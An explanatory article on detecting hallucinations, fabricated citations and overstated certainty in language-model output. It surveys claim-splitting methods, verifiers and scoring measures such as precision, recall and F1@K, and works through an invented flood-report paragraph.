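# Checking Generated Text for Hallucinations and Overstated Certainty

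## Kinds of error in generated text and how a check is scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of existing writing and then adjust it to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to draft news items, medical notes, legal briefs and official reports. The text is nearly always grammatical and often correct, but some of it is false, cites works that do not exist, or presents as settled what the evidence only suggests. Checking generated text means finding those passages before a reader relies on them.

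Such an error is usually called a "hallucination", although critics object that the word implies software has a mind. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on automatic summarization then applied it to any part of a summary that the original document did not support, even if that part was true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term also came to cover fluent but factually false statements. A hallucination, defined broadly enough to cover all these uses, is a statement in generated text that is presented as fact but is either false or unsupported by the source it should follow.

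### False about the world, or unfaithful to the source

The two halves of that definition can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This is correct about the world, but a grader checking the answer against the passage has to mark it wrong. A verdict of "hallucination" therefore means little until the checker has decided what counts as the truth for the purpose and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

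*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples about the Olympics. In the first, the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Summer Games took place on Mars and asks where the document says they were held. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document. In the second, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host. That answer is false after the Paris Games, but it is consistent with the training data. Bang and colleagues would not call the Tokyo answer a hallucination, because they reserve the word for departures from the input or the training data and treat factual error as a separate problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts both kinds of error as hallucinations, under the names "factuality" and "faithfulness".

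The wider usage is more practical for someone checking a finished text, who can rarely inspect the training data. An outdated host city misleads readers whatever its origin. Many papers also speak of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, but the meanings of these labels vary. In the older usage, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations are statements that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Bang and colleagues redefined "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data, and Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, describes their scheme with the two words swapped. It is therefore safer to name what the text contradicts.

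### Errors in citations and in certainty

Citations add two more kinds of error. A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. Naser asked ten commercial models, most of them small, for scholarly references in four fields and looked up all 69,557 results in three bibliographic databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% had no confident match. Some fabrications are only partly invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes work by Ansari, who sorted by hand 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Ansari classed 66 as wholly invented and 27 as partly corrupted. The partly corrupted ones are hard for a checker to classify, because a garbled reference to a real paper can look much like an invented title under a real author's name.

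An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not contain what the text attributes to it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) gives this error its own level on a severity scale. Every bibliographic detail is valid, and finding the fault often requires the full text of the work. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *HalluHard*, a test built from difficult questions. A model's answer correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

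In the same test, web search reduced both faults, but unsupported content remained more common than missing or wrong references. On questions about research papers, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, failed to give a correct reference for 38.6% of claims when it worked from memory and for 7.0% when it could search the web. The share of claims whose content the reference did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with search, that share was still 51.6%. Fan and colleagues say these rates stayed high partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

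Overstatement is wording that expresses more certainty or generality than the evidence warrants. Often the only fault is a missing hedge, a word such as "suspected" or "may" that lowers the certainty of a statement. Another form is false precision. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A checker can also introduce overstatement when copying out a claim. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, so a checker who drops the "likely" checks a claim that isn't in the text. Training may favour overstatement, because developers tune models on the preferences of human raters. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), those raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

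All of these errors appear in fluent prose because a model learns form far more easily than particular facts. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* explains to biologists that a model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. A model learns grammar and spelling well because they recur constantly in the training text, but a given person's birthday may appear there once or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this leads to errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods. In their simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of them wrong. Its wrong answers are still dates, in the right place in the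 sentence. References are especially easy to fabricate because they follow a rigid template that a model can fill with likely authors, venues and technical terms, as *GhostCite* (2026) describes. Later training reduces such guessing but does not end it, partly because most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know". In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and expressly allowed the answer "NA". About a third of the responses classified the nonexistent microbe anyway, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

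### A sample paragraph

The following paragraph is invented, and so are the places and people in it.

> (1) Floods displaced 48,000 people in the northern district, according to the government bulletin of 3 May. (2) Cholera has been confirmed in two camps. (3) A 2024 study by Marten and Osei found that such floods double cholera risk. (4) The district capital stands on the river's east bank.

Suppose the bulletin exists and gives three facts: 48,000 people affected, 18,000 displaced, and cholera suspected. Suppose also that Marten and Osei never wrote such a study, and that the capital is on the east bank.

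Sentence 1 attaches a number from the bulletin to the wrong word, so its citation doesn't support it. The error is hard to catch by skimming because a search of the bulletin for "48,000" will find a match. If the bulletin's count is right, the sentence is also factually wrong, by 30,000 people.

Sentence 2 is an overstatement. Laboratory tests may confirm cholera next week, but on the evidence of the bulletin nobody can yet write "confirmed".

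Sentence 3 relies on a fabricated citation for its claim that floods of this kind double the risk of cholera. A real study might support or contradict the claim, so removing the citation does not settle it. Until someone finds such a study, Liu and colleagues would have a checker mark the claim unknown rather than false.

Sentence 4 is true but has no citation. A check that counts every uncited sentence as an error, or that uses only the bulletin as evidence, will flag it.

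### Precision, recall and false alarms

A claim is one statement from a text that a checker can find true or false by itself. A check, whether a person or a program carries it out, sorts claims into those it flags as wrong and those it lets through. Its recall is the share of the false claims that it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right. A false alarm is a correct claim or genuine citation that the check flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that meet this fate. (Papers that grade a text's citations, and not a check, use "precision" and "recall" in other senses.)

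Suppose a report has 200 claims, 10 of them false, and a check catches 90% of false claims but wrongly flags 10% of true ones. It will catch 9 of the 10 errors and also flag 19 of the 190 true claims. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 32%, because just 9 of its 28 flags are correct. About two-thirds of the flagged claims that a reviewer investigates will be true.

The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure of how useful this check is. The check judges 180 of the 200 claims correctly, or 90%, but a useless check that flagged nothing would judge 190 correctly, or 95%. The 28 flags are still useful because only one of the 172 claims that pass is false, about 0.6%, compared with 5% of the claims in the original report.

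Precision depends heavily on how many errors there were to begin with. If *e* is the share of claims that are false, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *re* / (*re* + *f*(1 − *e*)).

With the same check and the same 200 claims, the expected results are:

| False claims in the report | Flags | Flags that are right | Precision | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | about 22 | about 2 | 8% | fewer than 1 |
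| 10 (5%) | 28 | 9 | 32% | 1 |
| 60 (30%) | 68 | 54 | 79% | 6 |

Both ends of that range occur in practice. Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On their own harder questions, the best system they tried got about 30% of claims wrong. A precision figure from one kind of text therefore does not apply to another. When errors are rare, precision also depends more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. In the report with 10 false claims, perfect recall would raise precision only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 49%.

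False alarms also make the published fabrication rates somewhat too high, because real references are counted as fabricated. Naser had a second model, with web search, recheck 75 of the references that the database lookup had classed as fabricated, and it found that 8 of them existed.

Every one of these scores requires knowing which claims are false, and finding that out takes a lot of work. To test their automatic judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label just over 120 claims about research papers, which took around ten hours. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts about content, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. With so few claims, a figure like that could be off by about six points either way by chance alone, so a small difference between two checks deserves little weight.

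Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a model's answers matches the share of answers that are correct at each confidence level. Similarly, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

### The order of a full check

Fan and colleagues' automatic judge extracts claims together with their references, then searches the web in up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough evidence. It fetches full texts, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to roughly 1,500 words. It then gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content, and passes undecided cases to a model that can run further searches.

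A full check of a document follows much the same sequence but adds human review and a check of certainty. Methods that measure only the model's own uncertainty need no outside evidence, so they can run right after the first step to show which claims to look at first.

1. Split the text into claims, keep every hedge, and rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. "Such floods" in sentence 3 has to become floods like those in the northern district.
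2. For each claim with a citation, find out whether the cited work exists. Marten and Osei's study drops out here, before anyone spends time looking for its text.
3. Read the works that do exist and decide whether they support the claims. Sentence 1 fails at this point.
4. Look for evidence on claims that had no citation or have just lost one. A map settles sentence 4, and the doubling of cholera risk needs a real study.
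5. Compare the certainty of the wording with the strength of the evidence. The bulletin, which turned up in the search for sentence 2, has "suspected" where the text has "confirmed".
6. Have a person go through the flags, discard the false alarms, and correct or cut the rest.

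## Splitting a text into claims and scoring the result

A generated paragraph is often partly right, so a single verdict on it is of little use to an editor. Most automatic checkers therefore first split the text into claims (decomposition), then look for evidence on each claim separately. Many claims stop making sense outside their paragraph ("He won it twice"), so checkers also need to rewrite them to make sense on their own (decontextualization). Language models usually do both jobs, and they make mistakes in both. If a model misses a claim during decomposition, no later step can catch an error in it.

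### From sentences to claims

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), Metropolitansky and Larson present Claimify, a method that processes a text one sentence at a time, using the neighbouring sentences as context. A language model first checks whether the sentence contains anything that can be verified or refuted with evidence. It drops sentences that are purely opinion or advice and removes the uncheckable parts of mixed ones. For example, it would remove "iconic" from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" because only the numbers of stars and stripes can be checked.

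Next, the model checks each sentence for ambiguity, either in what a word or phrase refers to, as in "They will update the policy next year", or in grammar, where the sentence has two possible readings. If readers who had the context would probably agree on the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence to make that meaning plain. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. The three models that Metropolitansky and Larson tried each discarded at most 5.4% of sentences this way. A person should still look at those sentences, since a reader won't be able to interpret them either.

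Finally, the model splits what remains into claims and puts any context it had to infer in square brackets. Following the same steps by hand on the sample paragraph gives six claims:

| Sentence | Claims |
|---|---|
| 1 | The government bulletin of 3 May reports that floods displaced 48,000 people in the northern district. |
| 1 | Floods displaced 48,000 people in the northern district. |
| 2 | Cholera has been confirmed in two camps [in the northern district]. |
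| 3 | A 2024 study by Marten and Osei found that floods [like those in the northern district] double cholera risk. |
| 3 | Floods [like those in the northern district] double cholera risk. |
| 4 | The capital [of the northern district] stands on the river's east bank. |

The first step removes nothing here because the paragraph contains no opinions. It would have removed a sentence like "The government should be ashamed". Sentences 1 and 3 produce two claims each because whether a source reported something and whether it is true are separate questions. The rewritten version of sentence 2 has to keep the word "confirmed", because otherwise nobody can check it for overstatement.

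Sentence 4 doesn't name the river, but that is probably harmless. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. The missing date in sentence 2 is more serious, because the verdict could change within a week. Claimify can catch a vague phrase such as "next year", but it may let through a sentence like "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which leaves out the time but has no ambiguous phrase.

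### From FActScore to Claimify

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces the early steps of this approach, which took shape over about two years. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) split biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reported the percentage that a reference source such as Wikipedia supported. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) covered other subjects and added steps to replace vague references and discard irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues objected that the relevance step also discarded many checkable claims. Their method, VeriScore (2024), reads the surrounding sentences and extracts only claims that evidence could settle.

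Metropolitansky and Larson compared these methods with Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, after three annotators had marked which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. VeriScore extracted claims from only 68% of the checkable sentences. SAFE extracted them from 99.5%, but also from more than 93% of the sentences with nothing to check, a case its instructions do not cover. Claimify extracted claims from 94% of the checkable sentences and 12% of the others. Its lead over VeriScore was wider for individual details within sentences, where it covered 88% of the checkable ones and VeriScore covered 56%. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the test, and they used a single collection of answers, so the exact margins may not carry over to other texts.

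Keeping the necessary context in each claim proved harder. In a test of this, a model wrote the fullest possible version of each claim, evidence was retrieved for both versions, and the verdicts were compared. The missing context made a difference for about 19% of Claimify's claims and for 21% or 22% of the other methods' claims. Sometimes the verdict changed, and in other cases the evidence supporting the shorter claim was about something else. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" came from a sentence about the architect of a president's immigration policies, but an article about a man who designs buildings could be taken as support for it.

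### How small a claim should be

A claim that is too large can hide an error among correct statements. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, joined between one and nine single-sentence claims into passages and had a checker give one verdict on each passage. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.94 for one sentence to 0.62 for nine. (Some of that fall may come from the mix of passages, since long ones contain an error more often.)

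Splitting helped with the longer passages, but only up to a point. For six-sentence passages, F1 rose from 0.68 with no splitting to 0.79 with two pieces, then fell back to 0.68 with nine. Single sentences scored best unsplit, and cutting them into nine pieces lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.85.

Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a verifier's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. The original text has complexity *k*ₒ and the average piece has complexity *k*ₚ. If *e* is the error from searching for evidence once, and *E* is the combined error from splitting the text and searching many times, then

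change in accuracy = *A*(*k*ₚ)(1 − *E*) − *A*(*k*ₒ)(1 − *e*).

Smaller pieces raise *A*(*k*ₚ), but they also raise *E*. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two errors separately, so the formula describes the pattern and cannot predict the best number of pieces. It does explain why good verifiers gain less, since they already cope with complex text. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting in the style of FActScore raised the balanced accuracy of a weak verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%. It lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims.)

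They read cases where splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one and found four kinds of damage: lost context, ambiguity, needless fragments and changed meaning. The kind of damage varies with the splitting instructions. For example, one of their passages ends by naming two factors that the success of the Su-57, a fighter aircraft, will depend on. FActScore's method produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves unclear what the factor affects. VeriScore's method dropped the whole sentence. Some of the damage can be repaired. When a model reviewed and corrected its own FActScore-style splits of ChatGPT answers, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

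Fragments also inflate a text's score. Only one of the six claims from the sample paragraph, the one about the capital, is supported, which gives a score of 17%. A splitter that divides the text more finely could add that floods struck the district, that they displaced people, that the government issued a bulletin on 3 May, that the district has a capital and that the capital stands on a river. All five are true, so the paragraph now scores 6 out of 11, or 55%, even though its wording is the same.

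The best claim size may depend on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) found that different verifiers were most confident with claims of different sizes. One small Llama model, using retrieved evidence, did best with two facts per claim. Training a splitting policy to suit its verifier raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

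### Keeping the context attached

Decomposition removes context from a claim and decontextualization adds it back, so each step can undo the other. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of a generated biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Decomposition separates the true claim "He was a director" from the false one about the 1930s. Decontextualization can then turn the true claim into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false.

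DnDScore gives the verifier both the short claim and a longer version with added context, and tells it to judge only the short one, using the long one to understand it. Across several orders of splitting and adding context, with and without this change to the verifier, the average share of supported claims in the same biographies ranged from 33% to 62%. Many bare claims had failed only because the verifier could not identify who "he" or "she" referred to. But a higher score is not necessarily more accurate, because adding context before splitting can repeat the same easy fact for every sentence, which inflates the score.

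Several methods from 2026 keep each claim together with its qualifiers, which are the times, places or conditions that limit it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An atomic splitter may produce only the population figure, which is wrong for other years and other definitions of France. If the whole sentence counts as one claim, a wrong year lowers the score as much as a wrong population. TriQua stores a core statement, that France has a population of 64.5 million, and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The verifier receives all three parts together but marks each one separately, so if only the year were wrong, the other two parts would still be marked correct.

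On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores were 4% to 10% closer to human scores than VeriScore's. But its partial credit can seem too high. In "Floods displaced 48,000 people in the northern district", the core claim is false and the location is correct, so the sentence gets half marks even though its only new information is wrong. On a separate set of short claims supplied with evidence, checking each claim whole gave the best overall results, as Hu and colleagues would predict.

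*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) has the model list the relationships in a sentence, such as attribution, cause, time and negation, before it writes any claims. After training, a small model working this way produced about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's instructions, and its claims led to more accurate verdicts. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits sentences less often. Its program maps which people, places and things a sentence connects, checks simple sentences whole, and examines the parts only when the map is disconnected or has long chains. Either way, the verifier receives the full sentence, including its negations, quantities and attributions.

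### Precision, recall and F1@K

Once a verifier has judged every claim, the verdicts can be combined into a score. "Precision" and "recall" now grade the text, whereas in the previous section they graded the check. If a text contains *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

precision: *P* = *S* / *T*.

An answer with one safe claim gets perfect precision, so precision alone favours saying very little. SAFE introduced a target, *K*, for the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. Recall is the share of that target the answer reaches, up to a maximum of 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

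recall: *R* = min(1, *S* / *K*)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose an answer contains 25 claims, 15 of them supported, and *K* is 20. Precision is 15/25 = 0.60, recall is 15/20 = 0.75 and F1@K is 0.67.

Adding five true but irrelevant claims brings the answer to 30 claims, 20 of them supported. Precision rises to 0.67, recall reaches 1, and F1@K rises 13 points to 0.80, even though the answer is now longer and worse.

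### How stable the score is

This happens in practice. In a study from October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more factual, each with reported gains on its own tests. They could not fully reproduce any of the results. They then trained the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method and used VeriScore to score its answers to 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual requests. No method substantially improved on the untrained model. Their training runs were shorter than the original ones, so the methods might do better at full scale.

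About two fifths of the long answers contained true but irrelevant claims. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. That answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the model's training reward, a measure close to precision. For every method that gave long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other requests. These drops are upper limits, because the model that judged relevance was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

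The lists of claims also varied, with fewer than half of the answers producing the same list when scored twice. Scores also depended on how answers without claims were counted. One training method reduced the model to answers of about one word, most of which contained no claims. Its precision on the general requests was 0.10 if answers without claims counted as zero and 0.78 if they were left out.

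*K* is usually the median number of claims in the compared models' answers, so it changes with the choice of models. The same biographies from the untrained model had an F1@K of 0.44 with *K* at 5 and 0.33 with *K* at 29. One training method's small gain was statistically significant with *K* at 20 but not at 23.

Changing the evidence had a larger effect. When the team checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and two trained models that had scored below it now scored above it. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A claim that the evidence does not mention counts against the text just as a false one does, so a narrow source lowers any text's score. The choice of judge also mattered, at least for short answers. Replacing GPT-4o with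 another model changed up to a third of the verdicts on one set of questions.

To test VeriScore's accuracy, two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed that 24 of the 300 were not claims. On whether the web evidence supported a claim, they agreed 78% of the time, and VeriScore matched their shared verdicts 84% of the time. It matched them on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

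An editor can therefore mostly trust that the evidence supports an accepted claim, but about one rejection in three is a false alarm. If those rates held for the answer with 25 claims, about 18 would be supported rather than 15, raising its precision from 0.60 to 0.72. This correction is rough because the rates exclude the claims on which the two people disagreed, which are probably harder.

F1@K figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same splitter, *K*, evidence and judge. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of unanswered questions alongside any score, and taking relevance into account.

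### Measuring what a text leaves out

*K* sets how many supported claims an answer needs but not which ones, so an answer can reach the target with trivia and omit the fact that a reader most needs. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace the number with a list of facts. Their program retrieves documents on the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them into a weight *w*. Then

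weighted recall = (sum of *w* for the facts the answer covers) / (sum of *w* for all the facts).

For the flood report, the list might contain the bulletin's three facts (48,000 affected, 18,000 displaced, cholera suspected), each with a weight of 1, and the capital's location, with a weight of 0.25. The sample paragraph gets only the location right. Its unweighted recall is 1/4, or 0.25, but its weighted recall is 0.25/3.25, or about 0.08, which better reflects how useful the paragraph would be to a relief worker.

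Jafari and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 and found them generally better at covering the most important facts than at covering the full list. With all facts weighted equally, recall on biographies was only 3% to 11%. They conclude that models do better on precision than on recall. This holds for two of their three sets of questions, but on the third, half of the models had higher recall than precision. The weights depend on a language model's ratings of importance, and the list contains only facts that the search retrieved, so a fact that the search missed never counts as an omission.

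## Finding evidence for a claim and judging whether it supports it

For each claim on the list, a search finds passages that might settle it, and a verifier (a model or program) decides whether they support it. Evidence supports a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim based on that evidence. The verifier can judge only the passages it receives, so it usually reaches a bad verdict when the search is poor.

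### From query to verdict

The checker in *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has its model judge from memory the claims it is surest of, then searches the open web for evidence on the rest, using each claim as the query. Earlier checkers took their evidence from the snippets under search results, which averaged 24 words and often broke off mid-sentence. FaStfact downloads whole pages, which average about 7,000 words. It then splits the pages into chunks and ranks the chunks with BM25, a formula that gives higher scores to those containing the claim's rarer words.

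The verifier reads the top chunks and picks one of five verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence, or unverifiable. "Unverifiable" is for opinions and vague statements that should not have been included in the list of claims to check. In a test on 400 long answers, human annotators agreed with the exact verdict on 85% of claims overall, but on only 69% of claims from biographies.

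Many checkers use only three verdicts: supported, contradicted and not enough evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) prompts the model with a claim and the five best evidence sentences. The model must not use outside knowledge and must pay close attention to numbers, units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately".

Sentence 1 of the sample paragraph shows why the wording of the query matters. A search for "floods displaced 48,000 people in the northern district" favours pages that repeat the figure, including any that repeat the mistake. A second query without the number can find pages that give a different count.

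Suppose the search finds the bulletin. The verifier has to match the place, the date, the number and the thing the number counts. Everything matches except the last. The bulletin gives 48,000 people as affected and 18,000 as displaced, and a flood can affect people, by ruining their crops or their water supply, without driving them from home. The right verdict still depends on how much of the bulletin the search returned:

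| Passage the verifier receives | Verdict on "Floods displaced 48,000 people in the northern district" |
|---|---|
| Bulletin: 48,000 affected, 18,000 displaced | Contradicted |
| Bulletin, cut off after "48,000 affected" | Not enough evidence |
| News page: "48,000 displaced, the government said" | Supported, because the page makes the same mistake |

A verifier with only two verdicts would return "not supported" for both of the first two rows. An editor then wouldn't know whether a claim is contradicted and needs correcting, or is unsettled and needs another search.

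*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) includes its prompt for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026. The model must reject a claim if any important part is missing from the evidence, has the wrong number, time or entity, or is too broad. Neither this prompt nor the three-verdict one mentions the error in sentence 1, where a correct number is attached to the wrong category. Anyone checking casualty or aid figures should probably add that error to the prompt.

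### One document or the open web

Checking a claim against a supplied document settles only whether the document supports it. If a verifier reads an entire bulletin and finds no count of 48,000 displaced people, the bulletin does not report one. This doesn't establish how many people left their homes, because the bulletin could be wrong.

A search of the open web can get closer to that answer if it finds good sources, but finding nothing establishes very little, because the evidence may be offline or the query may have missed it. A verdict of "not enough evidence" therefore counts against a sentence that cites the document, but in a web search it mostly means the search should continue.

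Newer models still need the narrow check. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how faithfully models summarize documents they are given. In October 2026, the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates on it of 6.5% to 19.2%.

Some sources are too large for any model to read. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) pairs claims with 80 public databases, with an average of 4.6 million records per claim. To check a claim, such as one naming the five California cities with the lowest school enrolment, a model has to write database queries and judge from the results. GPT-5 mini did best of the 30 models tested, with 83% of its verdicts correct, while more than half of the models scored below 55%. Without access to the data, GPT-5 mini got 37% correct, close to the 33% expected from guessing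 among three verdicts.

The models differed most in how they used "not enough information". GPT-5 mini recognized 78% of the claims that the database could not settle, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized 68%. They usually judged the rest to be supported or refuted. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, recognized 94% but also answered "not enough information" for many claims that the data did settle. How far a user can trust that answer depends on the model. When GPT-5 mini gave it, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 45% for Qwen3 8B.

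### Small verifiers trained on pairs of texts

A small verifier learns from thousands of pairs of texts, each labeled by whether the first supports the second. Labeled examples of real errors are scarce, so Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 write most of their new training data. In one of their two methods, a model splits a claim into facts and writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined. For "Floods displaced 18,000 people", these might be "The shelters registered 18,000 people" and "Everyone in the shelters had fled the floods". GPT-4 works all the sentences into a document that supports the claim, then writes another version with one sentence left out. That version usually doesn't support the claim. Because the two documents are almost the same, the verifier can't learn to judge support by how closely a document resembles the claim.

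Tang and colleagues combined 14,000 such examples with 21,000 difficult sentence pairs from an existing collection. Their best model takes a document and a claim and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for "supported". It has no separate label for contradictions, which were rare in the test data. If there are several documents, a claim counts as supported when any one of them supports it.

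MiniCheck introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten sets of claims and documents with human labels. The small MiniCheck model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on it, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. That saving matters to a developer who scores millions of claims. But even at those prices, checking a report of 200 claims with GPT-4 would have cost less than two dollars, so an editor has little reason to choose the small model for its price.

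Neither score is high enough for the checker to be used without human review. Suppose a checker correctly classifies 78% of supported claims and 78% of unsupported ones. If 10% of the claims in a text are unsupported, only 28% of the claims it flags will actually be unsupported.

Small verifiers can also be misled by wording that matches the document. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model to write a short explanation before each verdict. The model has a seventh as many parameters as the newer 7B version of MiniCheck. It scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, against 77.4% for the larger model, but this lead means little because they trained it on the benchmark's own development examples. When trained without the explanations, it scored only 57.5%. It wrongly accepted some claims because they reused the document's phrases. A verifier could make the same error with Sentence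 1, which has the same number and place as the bulletin.

Both models did worse on claims that required a calculation from figures in the document, scoring 51% to 52%, where guessing would get 50%. Extra training raised the smaller one to 61%. Checking a claim that floods displaced more than a third as many people as they affected would require this kind of calculation, and the obvious remedy is to use a calculator.

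### Large models with instructions and worked examples

A large general model can act as a verifier without special training if the prompt contains the claim, the evidence and definitions of the verdicts. It usually does better if the prompt also includes a few worked examples.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compared 12 language models and MiniCheck on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They first checked the benchmarks' labels. Four language models judged every example, and wherever at least one disagreed with the human label, three other models judged the dissenting model's reasoning. People then reviewed the 344 cases that had passed all three judges, spending about four minutes on each. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). The dissenting model was plainly wrong in only 68 of the 344 cases.

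Many of the ambiguous cases depended on what a reader may assume beyond the evidence. One required knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club. Another kind involved rounding, such as a claim of 1000 when the document has 1000.3.

Cleaning the labels moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among the nine models that Seo and colleagues ranked. MiniCheck's score, an average of F1 over the two verdicts, rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the OpenAI reasoning model o1 improved more, from 72.7 to 85.4. Adding nine worked examples to o1's prompt, three for each of three verdicts, raised its score to 88.7, the best result in the study. The same examples helped all but one of the 12 language models.

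The clean-up may slightly inflate large models' scores. Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels only where a large model disagreed with the label, so any mistake that the models shared with the annotators remained. However, they excluded the four models used to find errors from the ranking. They also warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and sampled the examples first.

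MiniCheck trailed o1 mainly on claims that require combining several facts. On a set with financial tables and similar material, it scored 59.3, against 75.1 for o1 with examples, while on scientific claims it scored 89.8 against 93.2. This suggests using different verifiers for different kinds of claims. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) sent directly stated claims to two small verifiers and claims that needed inference to GPT-4o, which had to set out numbered premises. Balanced accuracy averaged 74.6% across five datasets, compared with 67.2% when the small verifiers checked every claim and 72.6% when GPT-4o did.

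The premises also make a verdict easier to review. One claim held that SriLankan Airlines flew only Airbus aircraft, apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. The evidence confirmed that the air-taxi service had ended but did not mention the rest of the fleet, so an editor could see from the listed premises that the Airbus part still needed a source. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* instead passes a claim to GPT-6 Astra when a cheaper verifier has low confidence.

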